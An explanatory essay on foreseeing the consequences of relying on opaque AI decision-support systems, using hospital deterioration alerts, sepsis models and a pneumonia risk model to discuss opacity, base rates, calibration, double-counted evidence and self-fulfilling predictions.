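# Foreseeing the consequences of delegating decisions to opaque AI decision-support systems

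## What does it mean to delegate a decision to an opaque system?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, ranking or recommendation for a decision that the person formally makes. Organisations increasingly build these systems with machine learning, a family of methods in which a program fits its internal settings to past cases instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The people who use the system often cannot find out how it produced its output from the facts of a case. They must still make the decision, and its consequences usually fall on someone else.

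A radiologist may read a mammogram alongside a program that marks possible early cancers. A judge setting bail may have an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss the trial date, and a child-welfare worker may have a score that ranks reports of neglect by urgency. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024), a review of algorithmic decision support in organisations, lists all three fields among the technology's uses. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes military object-identification software that flags possible threats on video and leaves a human to decide what happens next.

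Meyer's main point is that people make choices at every stage of this process. Someone decides to support a given decision with software, someone picks the data and the procedure, and someone decides how the organisation will use the output. The doctor or judge who reads a score therefore relies on earlier choices, made mostly by people she has never met.

### The ward alert

CHARTWatch, a hospital alert system that warns of a patient's deterioration, went into use in 2020 on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. It draws on more than 100 aspects of a patient's history and present condition, according to the hospital group's own account, *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (Unity Health Toronto, 2024). *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) explains that once an hour a program pulls the latest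 vital signs and laboratory results and puts each patient in a high-, medium- or low-risk group. When a patient moves into the high-risk group, a message goes to the phone that the ward team carries.

In the simplest version of the case, one doctor gets one message from software we can call the ward alert. Her phone shows that a patient is at high risk. She can still see the patient and the chart, but she can't see which inputs raised the score, by how much, or whether one of them was a typing error. (The Toronto developers found a body temperature of 700 °C in their records and wrote code to trim such values.) The software forecasts deterioration, but the message doesn't include any estimate of what treatment would achieve. She has to choose between treating now, with the risks that treatment carries, and waiting.

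The absence of an alert from CHARTWatch is harder to interpret than an alert. The system sends no second message about the same patient for 48 hours, and none in the first 24 hours after a patient returns from intensive care, because too many alerts would wear the staff out. So when no alert arrives, the patient may be at low risk, or at high risk but covered by one of these rules.

### Opacity

Opacity is the user's inability to find out how the system got from its inputs to its output. Most philosophical treatments start from a definition that Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, wrote for computer simulations. Under this definition, a system is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Zednik (2019) adapts the definition to machine learning in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, taking these elements to be the steps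 or states that she could cite to explain what the system did. A system is therefore opaque only relative to a particular person. The statistician who fitted the ward alert can list its terms, but the doctor cannot, and the patient may not know that the software exists.

Jenna Burrell (2016) identifies three sources of opacity in a classification on which much of this literature builds. The first is secrecy, where a company or state keeps a system's workings to itself. The second is the user's lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is the scale and form of machine learning, where a model may combine so many quantities in such complex ways that even a skilled reader with full access cannot follow it. Disclosure removes secrecy, and an expert interpreter can make up for missing skill, but neither helps much with the third source. Müller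 (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases in which the institution could find out its reasons but does not pass them on, as when a bank tells an applicant only that the system has decided.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the training of a neural network is well understood. The procedure adjusts the network's connections step by step to reduce its errors, and beginners write their own versions as an exercise. The trained network, however, is hard to understand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that learning itself can remain opaque to researchers who have full access to its mechanism. These researchers already have the code, so publishing it would not help them.

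Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a person could understand it but lacks the skill or the time. For instance, a model may have too many connections to check, or its makers may retrain it every few weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the last version. A system is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, can understand it, for instance because its layers have no meaning that people can identify. Müller describes a similar category, "deep opacity", which experts cannot remove even with their best efforts. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

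That conclusion may be premature. Humphreys described some systems as impossible for a person to know, but Zednik reads him as meaning a practical impossibility that depends on the available time, money and computing power. On that reading, better analytical tools would reduce the number of systems that count as opaque in principle. One of Wood and Rebera's own grounds, that people may not yet know the mathematics that governs a system, also allows for this change.

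CHARTWatch has the milder kind of opacity. Pou-Prom and colleagues tried neural networks but chose a simpler statistical model, built from regression curves, because it performed about as well. An analyst with the code could probably work out in an afternoon why one patient's score rose. The doctor who gets the alert on her phone cannot, so it is opaque to her in practice. Whether an analyst could explain the score makes little difference to her decision tonight, but it matters a good deal to the hospital, which could pay for the analysis if it thought the explanation worthwhile.

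Hospitals also use warning scores whose calculation is fully visible, but such scores can still be poor guides. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes NEWS2, the standard score across the National Health Service in England, which staff calculate from a patient's vital signs alone. A nurse can check the sum by hand, but the score produces many false alarms and leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results.

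People sometimes choose opacity, too. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports Meskhidze's distinction between models that people cannot see into and models that they deliberately treat as black boxes to ignore details that don't matter for their purpose. Doctors treat much laboratory equipment that way, and this is generally accepted. Whether a doctor can also ignore the workings of the ward alert depends on what the doctor needs to know to act well.

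### Degrees of delegation

Delegating a decision means letting the system's output settle all or part of it, whether or not a person signs it. In the lightest case, the software only supplies information. For example, the ward's patient list shows a risk group beside each name, and the doctor decides how to respond. A recommendation goes further because it names an action. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) presents models of this type. A doctor who used one would receive a suggested treatment, whereas CHARTWatch leaves that choice to her.

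A default is stronger still, since the output starts a course of action that continues unless someone departs from it. CHARTWatch comes close to this, because the hospital's protocol for a high-risk alert has nurses measure vital signs every four hours, and a doctor who wants less frequent checks has to go against the protocol. Doctors and nurses kept some freedom in practice. Pou-Prom and colleagues found that about 65 per cent of alerts led to the expected checks in the first months and about 74 per cent a year later.

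Under routine sign-off, a person approves every output but examines hardly any. Workload alone can cause this. Meyer notes that an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a human needs several minutes for one. An officer who had to sign a thousand an hour would have less than four seconds for each, so the signature would be almost no evidence that anyone had thought about the case.

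When a system acts autonomously, no person signs off on its decisions. Wood and Rebera imagine their object-identification software mistakenly flagging an unarmed man. If a human decides what to do next, she looks at the video, sees no weapon, and doesn't act on the error. If the same software is part of a weapon that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat, perhaps beyond the range of its operator's radio link, there may be nobody who can stop it.

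The example is less reassuring about human deciders than it looks, because the officer catches the error using video, which gives her independent evidence that settles the question immediately. The ward doctor has no equivalent evidence. The alert exists because a patient who will collapse tomorrow can look well tonight, so a normal examination does not show that the alert is wrong.

This is one way a person who formally decides may still have delegated the decision. The test is whether the doctor would have acted differently with the same patient if the system's output had been different. If she would have treated after an alert and waited without one, whatever she found at the bedside, the output determined the decision and her signature recorded it. If the alert would have changed her decision only in close cases, she delegated those cases. In either case, she may be right to defer if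 she has good evidence that the alert outperforms her own judgement.

Delegation can also happen before anyone decides on treatment. In Toronto, the charge nurses receive the risk groups by email twice a day and use them to assign staff, sending more experienced nurses to high-risk patients where possible. Even if a doctor then judged every patient with an open mind, the software would still have influenced which patients were watched most closely, and therefore what she was able to notice.

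Engineers and lawyers say a human is "in the loop" when the system cannot proceed without her approval, and "on the loop" when it proceeds while she watches and can step in. Wood and Rebera object that neither arrangement guarantees she will be able to intervene, because she may not understand the system or its effects well enough, may be too slow, or may be subject to automation bias.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and to discount evidence against it. It leads people to act on bad advice, as when the doctor treats a patient whose chart clearly contradicts the alert, and to miss problems when no advice comes, as when she passes over a visibly ill patient because her phone showed no alert. Deferring to the advice is bias only when the person neglects contrary evidence that they had or could easily have had. Advice also often goes unread. Meyer cites a review of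 clinical decision support in which practitioners used the system in an average of only 34.2 per cent of the cases where they could have.

### Foresight and when it is needed

Foresight is a justified estimate, made before acting, of what is likely to follow from each available option, including following the advice. It does not require certainty. Müller remarks that humans hardly ever know the full implications of what they do, and that it is never clear in advance which knowledge will turn out to be relevant. But a lucky guess is not foresight, because the person must be able to give her grounds for the estimate if asked.

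Opacity hides how the system got from the patient's data to the alert, while foresight concerns what happens after the alert, once the doctor treats or waits. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over how much a user must know about how an alert was produced to foresee the consequences of acting on it, and the answer may vary with who needs the foresight and when.

The organisation first needs to foresee the consequences when it decides whether to adopt the system. It has to consider a whole population of future patients, and trials provide the best evidence. Unity Health Toronto reports 26 per cent fewer unanticipated deaths on the general medicine ward after CHARTWatch was introduced, with deaths outside palliative care at 1.6 per cent of patients, down from 2.1 per cent. The researchers did not assign patients at random. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal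 Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a comparison of the ward with its own past and with specialist units that had no alerts over the same period. The design is reasonable, but the pandemic fell in the middle of the study, and the general medicine ward had the main responsibility for the hospital's COVID-19 ward patients, so the specialist units did not go through the same upheaval. The comparison also tests the software, protocol and extra nursing checks together, so a hospital that bought the software but skipped the extra checks would have little reason to expect the same result.

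Before the launch, the Toronto team ran the software silently for months, without sending its predictions to the ward. The silent run revealed unreliable database connections. During the same period, the laboratory switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, so the developers had to rescale that input. A silent run can show how well the software predicts, but because nobody acts on the predictions, it can't show what happens when people do.

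The doctor needs foresight later, when an alert arrives about one patient. She has minutes to decide, and the hospital's evidence consists of averages over patients unlike hers. That evidence may not measure performance per alert, either. *P-WIN deployment*, on a warning system for a children's intensive care unit, notes that evaluations of earlier systems counted patients or admissions, while clinicians encounter such systems one alert at a time. The doctor can therefore be right to disregard an alert from a system the hospital was right to adopt, or right to act on one from a system it should have rejected.

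People need to foresee a system's consequences again once it is in continued use, because the effects of many decisions accumulate and circumstances drift away from those of the trial. Meyer writes that somebody may, or should, evaluate a system constantly while it is in use, but organisations do not always appoint anyone to do so. Toronto had a committee that met weekly at first and monthly later. In March 2022, after staff reported that a few patients were generating a very large number of alerts, the team began to silence every alert after a patient's fifth, although the patient list still showed the high risk. A doctor who had learned in 2020 how to interpret the absence of an alert would have had to learn again, because it could now also mean that the patient had already triggered five.

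## What must a user know to work out the consequences of following advice?

In decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, people compare options by their expected value. To find an option's expected value, a person lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds the results. A doctor who does this for treating and for waiting has foresight about both, as long as she has grounds for the probabilities and values she uses.

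On the ward, the comparison comes down to three quantities. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, in the sense that she will deteriorate unless someone treats her. Let B be the benefit of treating an ill patient instead of waiting. Let H be the harm of treating a well one, for example through side effects or the loss of an intensive-care bed that somebody else needed. If the doctor treats, she gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. Treating has the better expected result when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H, and rearranging this gives

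p > H / (H + B).

The fraction on the right is the treatment threshold. If B is 4 and H is 1, failing to treat an ill patient is four times as bad as treating a well one, and the threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. A doctor who treated only when illness was more likely than not would fail to treat many patients worth treating.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, reach the same threshold for a person who combines her own confidence with the software's. They state it as a probability of being well, so with these values the doctor should wait only if that probability is at least 80 per cent. The formula also works outside medicine. In a weather example from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, going without an umbrella in the rain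 is a loss of 100 and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50. A person should therefore take the umbrella once the chance of rain passes one in three.

### The ward alert in numbers

Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients and 5 per cent of them are ill. The alert flags 80 per cent of the ill patients and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the well ones. That is 40 of the 50 ill patients and 95 of the 950 well ones, so the doctor receives 135 alerts, of which 40 are correct. A flagged patient therefore has a 29.6 per cent probability of being ill, which is above the 20 per cent threshold, so the doctor should follow the alert.

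The alert catches 80 per cent of ill patients but is right only 29.6 per cent of the time because well patients outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1. Even a modest error rate among well patients therefore produces more false alerts than true ones. On a second ward, where only 1 per cent of patients are ill, the same alert is right 7.5 per cent of the time, so the doctor should not treat patients based on it.

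| | First ward | Second ward |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are ill | 5% | 1% |
| Ill patients with an alert | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Well patients with an alert | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 29.6% | 7.5% |
| Net result of treating every patient with an alert (B = 4, H = 1) | +65 | −67 |

The software is identical on both wards. With these error rates and values, following it does more good than harm only where more than about 3 per cent of patients are ill. A doctor who moved from the first ward to the second and kept following alerts would start doing more harm than good, and nothing on her phone would show the change. She couldn't detect it from full access to the model's workings either, because the base rate is a fact about the patients.

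The values matter just as much. If the treatment works less well in frail patients, so that B is 2 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 33 per cent and the doctor should wait on the first ward too. Patients may also value the outcomes differently than the hospital does. For example, H is higher for someone who dreads intensive care.

### When reported accuracy does not transfer

The calculation assumed that the alert's figures of 80 per cent and 10 per cent were correct. A hospital may know such figures only from the vendor or from studies elsewhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly adopt tools to predict sepsis (an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs) without validating them on their own patients.

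Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes from the maker of a widely used electronic record system. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases in an independent test published by Wong and colleagues in 2021. Its positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are right) was 12 per cent. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Earlier reports had put the model's accuracy higher.

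An alert with a positive predictive value of 12 per cent can still be useful. By the threshold formula, it justifies a response whose benefit to an ill patient is more than about seven times its harm to a well one. A second look at the patient would probably qualify, but a course of strong antibiotics might not. The low share of cases caught is a more serious problem, because a doctor who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would have been wrong about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

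Results also differed widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of this first version gave AUC values from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. It adds that many studies evaluate such a model by each patient's highest prediction, a method that does not show how often a single alert is right.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in November 2022. The first version applied fixed weights, while the second fits a more flexible model to local patients and uses a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUC values between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement. Performance still varied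 a great deal between institutions, and the positive predictive value was low enough for false alarms to be a burden. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

A model can have a high AUC and a low positive predictive value. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks ill patients above well ones, so the ward alert would have the same AUC on both imaginary wards, although it is worth following on only one. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of prediction tools, therefore calls for the positive predictive value and the share of cases caught at the alert threshold a hospital uses. It also notes that the frequency of sepsis in the data and the definition of a case strongly affect these figures. Two hospitals that define sepsis differently can correctly report different accuracy for the same model.

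### What the alert has already counted

Suppose the doctor on the first ward gets an alert, goes to the bedside and finds the patient eating lunch with a good appetite, a sign three times as common among well patients as among ill ones. The odds of illness were 40 to 95 before the visit. The sign divides them by three, which makes 40 to 285, or a probability of 12.3 per cent. That is below the threshold, so she should overrule the alert.

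This calculation assumes that the sign and the alert are independent once we know whether the patient is ill. Among ill patients, those with an alert must be as likely to eat well as those without one, and the same must hold among healthy patients. The assumption is plausible if the software has no information about appetite or anything correlated with it.

A doctor cannot lower the probability of illness just because a patient eats well if the software already uses nurses' records of meals. A patient who eats well and still triggers an alert must have other readings bad enough to outweigh her appetite. In the clearest case, a good appetite is no more common among the well patients with an alert than among the ill ones, and the probability stays at 29.6 per cent. The doctor should then follow the alert, because lowering the probability would count her appetite twice.

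So the right decision depends on whether the software has already used the sign, and the doctor cannot tell. The software may also have accounted for the sign only partly, because it gives the sign too little weight or uses only something related to it, such as blood sugar.

If the doctor overrules the alert when she should follow it, she gives up an average benefit of 0.48 per patient, in the units of B and H. If she follows it when she should overrule it, she causes an average loss of 0.38. If she considers both cases equally likely, her probability is about 21 per cent, so following the alert is better by a very small margin. Finding out which case she is in would add an average benefit of about 0.19 per patient, two-fifths of what she gains by following an ordinary alert on this ward.

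A human colleague could settle the matter quickly by replying that she had seen the patient eating but was still worried about the blood results. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues observe in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* that a doctor who disagrees with a machine-learning system cannot exchange arguments with it as she could with another doctor.

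The hospital can also find out without opening the software, by counting how many past patients with both an alert and a good appetite were ill. If the two signs are independent, about 12 in every 100 of these patients will have been ill. If the alert already fully reflects appetite, about 30 will. Predictions from a silent run like Toronto's would suit this well, because nobody acts on them. But the method works only for recorded signs, and much of what a doctor notices at the bedside never enters the chart, although those impressions are also the least likely to be among the software's inputs.

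*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which giving professional radiologists predictions from software did not improve their performance on average, but giving them information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also counted evidence twice, because they treated the predictions as independent of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues' August 2026 revision reports the same results. They conclude that, unless training or design can correct these mistakes, hospitals should assign most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the software alone.

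Sepsis alerts may be especially prone to this error. The second version of Epic's model uses medications and procedures as inputs, as well as laboratory results and vital signs. If a patient's score rises partly because a clinician has already started antibiotics, the alert partly reflects the staff's own suspicion, and they may mistake it for independent confirmation.

### How much new information the advice brings

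In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amin, Bennouna and colleagues work out when double-counting makes advice harmful. They split the effect of advice into the new information it brings and the loss from misusing it. One of their examples shows how much new information can add. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the software each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 per cent, but independent flags from both raise it to 83.1 per cent. If both had relied on the same feature of the same X-ray, the second flag would add almost nothing, and a doctor who believed the 83.1 per cent figure would greatly overestimate the probability of disease.

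Their general model measures overlap as the share of the software's evidence that the doctor already has. If the overlap is below half, advice improves the doctor's decisions even if she ignores the overlap completely. If it is above half and she ignores it, a weak system makes her decisions worse than they would be without advice, and only a strong enough system improves them. For example, if the overlap is two-thirds and the doctor's own evidence about the patient is exactly as precise as her prior knowledge, the software's evidence must be more than two-thirds as precise as her own before the advice helps her. The model assumes that the doctor knows exactly how reliable she and the software each are, and that her only error is to ignore the overlap. Though idealised, it shows that informative advice can do harm even when the software has no fault.

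Guo and colleagues measure the new information directly, by estimating how much adding the advice raises the best results achievable from the user's own judgements. To test the measure, they asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two models. The models were almost equally accurate, but one used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. The model with the disguised features reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the other by 5.96, with overlapping margins of error. The gap was wider, at 6.94 points against 5.31, when the screen highlighted the features on which the model had information that people lacked.

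By the same measure, the loss was larger in an existing study of fake videos. The software's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the useful information available, and people's own judgements contained about 15 per cent. The judgements of people who saw the software's predictions contained only about 30 per cent, so most of what the software could have added was missing from their final decisions. *ComplLLM* (2026) builds on this work by training language models to point out information in written records that was not used in existing decisions.

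These results suggest that a hospital should ask what evidence an alert uses before buying it, because accuracy figures describe only the software on its own. If two alerts are equally accurate, the hospital should generally prefer the one that uses evidence its doctors don't already consider.

### Why a calibrated probability may not be enough

A hospital might replace the bare alert with a probability, and most researchers would want that probability to be calibrated. A system is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so that 25 per cent of the patients given a 25 per cent probability of illness turn out to be ill. If the doctor had no information of her own, calibration would be enough, because she could compare the probability with her threshold.

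The user usually has information of her own, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that calibration may then not be enough. They assume that a rational person becomes more willing to treat a patient as her own confidence or the software's rises. In some situations, no rule of this kind gives the best results, even though the software is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is also a sound guide.

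A hypothetical example with 200 patients shows how this can happen. The alert gives half of them a risk of 15 per cent and the other half a risk of 25 per cent. Before she looks at her phone, the doctor is worried about half the patients in each group.

| | Alert shows 15% | Alert shows 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor worried | 14 of 50 ill (28%) | 9 of 50 ill (18%) |
| Doctor not worried | 1 of 50 ill (2%) | 16 of 50 ill (32%) |
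| All patients | 15 of 100 ill | 25 of 100 ill |

The alert is exactly calibrated, and the doctor's worry is also informative, since 23 of the 100 patients who worry her are ill, against 17 of the others. But with a treatment threshold of 20 per cent, she should treat the patients who worry her when the alert shows 15 per cent and not treat them when it shows 25. Few doctors would think of the best rule, which is to treat patients only when her worry and the alert conflict.

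The pattern has a plausible explanation. When the alert is high and the doctor is worried, both may be responding to the same fast pulse, which is sometimes only a sign of pain. When the alert is high and she is calm, the software may have picked up a blood result that she hasn't seen. In this example, using only sensible rules reduces the net benefit modestly, from 50 under the best rule of all to 45 under the best sensible rule, which is to treat everyone except patients who have a low reading and don't worry the doctor.

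Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that software should be aligned with its user, meaning that the true probability of illness never falls as the doctor's confidence and the software's rise. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the software separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. In the example, it would then show 28, 18, 2 or 32 per cent, and the doctor could rely on the number. But she would have to give the software her own estimate before it displayed anything, which would add a step to an urgent decision.

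Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people and a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw a calibrated probability from the software and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among people whose first guess was the poorer one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the better guess. Recalibrating the software for the least aligned group gained only about 2 points. The smaller figure is a better guide to what a redesign can achieve, because participants in that comparison saw cards with the same bias, while the groups behind the larger figure saw different samples.

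A doctor might also learn from experience when to trust the alert. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that alignment makes this easier. If the doctor distinguishes five levels of confidence and the alert has 100 possible readings, she may have to learn about each of the 500 combinations separately. Alignment reduces this to five thresholds, one for each level of her confidence. Their result requires her to learn after every decision whether the patient was really ill, whatever she did. This can work for infections, where laboratory culture results come back after the antibiotics have begun, but it works badly for deterioration, because successful treatment removes the evidence that the patient would have deteriorated.

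### The alternatives, and what the user must know

Besides treating at once or waiting, the doctor may be able to test a flagged patient first. Suppose a blood test could show without error whether the patient is ill. On the second ward, where 7.5 per cent of alerts are right, testing flagged patients and treating only those who test positive has an expected benefit of 0.30 per patient, before subtracting the burden of the test and the delay. Waiting has a value of zero by definition, and treating at once has a negative value, so testing is the best option if its total burden is less than 0.30. An alert that doesn't justify treatment can therefore still justify a test. On the first ward, testing is better than treating at once if its burden is less than 0.70 per patient. Real tests make errors, which lowers both limits.

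To work out the consequences of following advice, a user therefore needs to know:

- How accurate the advice is for cases like this one, which means how often it flags people who have the condition and how often it flags people who don't. A user can rarely check this alone. Barot (2024), in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, points out that checking a numerical score would usually mean repeating the inference that produced it. She looks instead to developers, who can tell users how they tested the system, how large its errors were, and on which tasks it does badly.
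- The base rate among the people to whom the user applies the system. A hospital can count this from its own records, and has to count again when a ward begins to admit different patients.
- The cost of each kind of error, for this patient and with the treatment available. No measure of the software's accuracy contains this information, and part of it has to come from the patient.
- What the advice has already counted. A list of inputs helps, and a count of past cases that combine the advice with a given sign helps more. Fischer (2024), in *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, suggests software that puts questions to the doctor, including questions about facts that are missing from the system's data.
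- The alternatives, including a test, a second opinion or closer observation, and what each is likely to achieve. Some systems supply part of this. Fischer describes one that might give surgery an 80 per cent chance of success and physical therapy 15 per cent. A ward alert supplies none of it, so the doctor has to bring this knowledge herself.

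## Why can accurate advice still have unforeseen consequences?

Most decision-support systems predict an outcome, but the person deciding needs to know how an action would change it. The ward alert forecasts deterioration, while the doctor's choice depends on how the patient would fare with treatment and without it. Only one of these ever happens, so no medical record contains both. Records show how earlier patients fared under the care they received, and a model fitted to those records predicts outcomes under that same care. The distinction is harmless for a weather forecast, since carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but it matters in a hospital because care strongly affects whether patients live or die.

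### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than the others. The rule was accurate for the data because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

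The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method in which each fact about a patient has a visible weight. The researchers still considered the networks too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to repair the asthma error, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what similar errors the networks contained. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, a network might predict a lower risk for them. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find the weight responsible and change it.

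Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer type of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, that such patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. To recognise the problem, they needed a readable model and some knowledge of how hospitals treat people with asthma, which the model did not contain.

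In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said that the original model was correct for a health insurer but needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatment. The insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, but the same accurate prediction is misleading for a doctor who is deciding what that care will be.

A hospital can look for this kind of error by checking what treatment the supposedly low-risk patients received in the past. If they received more than other patients did, the treatment may explain their low risk. An experiment would settle the question, but sending randomly chosen asthma patients home would be unethical because some could die.

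### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

The asthma error would eventually have shown up in deaths among patients the model had rated safe, but other errors make the model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of needless radiotherapy. It decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating patients who gain little from it. Those who would have gained most go untreated and die even sooner, which matches the model's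 prediction and makes it look accurate.

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients and has always treated both. With treatment, 80 per cent of group one and 40 per cent of group two survive. The hospital adopts a model that forecasts these rates exactly, and its doctors decide to treat only patients whose forecast chance of survival is above 50 per cent. Group two then goes untreated, and its survival rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent.

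| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Group one | Treated, 80 of 100 survive | Treated, 80 of 100 survive |
| Group two | Treated, 40 of 100 survive | Untreated, 20 of 100 survive |
| Total deaths | 80 | 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Twenty more people die, yet the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the launch had gone well.

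The AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes have moved apart, either because patients with good prospects did even better or because patients with poor prospects did even worse. The AUC is the same either way, so the hospital has to know whose treatment changed to tell which happened. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a deliberately simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, they found harmful models of this type, some with AUC gains of more than 0.1. They leave more realistic settings, where doctors already varied treatment from patient to patient, to future work.

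Checking calibration would reveal the problem in the invented case, because the model forecasts 40 per cent survival for group two and only 20 per cent now survive. But useful advice also produces mismatches like this. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated in use only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. A model that improves outcomes must therefore lose its calibration.

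Successful treatment can make the ward alert look less accurate than it was. On the first imaginary ward, the alert flagged 135 patients, of whom 40 were ill. If early treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of those 40, only 10 flagged patients deteriorate, along with the 10 ill patients whom the alert missed. Someone who counts deteriorations afterwards will conclude that the alert was right 7.4 per cent of the time, rather than 29.6 per cent, and caught half of the cases, rather than 80 per cent. The alert on the second ward was right almost as often as this, and acting on it did more harm than good, so the hospital can't tell from these numbers alone whether an alert is helping patients or should be switched off.

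A prognostic model can appear inaccurate because staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success. They recommend recording how often clinicians follow its advice, because apparently poor accuracy can be a good sign where staff act on most warnings. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest considering this possibility when interpreting results such as the 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model, which found a low AUC. The low AUC doesn't show that Epic's model was effective, because a weak model and an effective one can produce the same score. Telling them apart requires evidence about what staff did after each alert.

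The choice of outcome can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a model that predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Transfers to intensive care depend partly on staff decisions. If a doctor transfers a patient because of an alert, the transfer counts as a correct prediction even if the patient would have recovered on the ward. A hospital that evaluates such a model in use should therefore count deaths separately.

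### Trials of giving the advice

The most direct way to find out what effect advice has is to give it to some people and not to others. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole wards, hospitals or teams to work with or without the system, then compare patient outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to use. It tests the combined effect of the system and how staff use its advice, and nobody needs to understand the model to run it.

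Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, show why randomisation matters. They apply a simple rule to the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, so they are not opaque. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better results for patients. The randomised trials found less benefit and, in places, possible harm.

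*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports the most surprising result, from a randomised trial in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. Among 6,030 patients, 21.3 per cent of those with alerts died, needed dialysis or got worse within 14 days, against 20.9 per cent of those without, according to the NHS's summary of the trial. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 per cent of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6 per cent of those without, according to Physician's Weekly.

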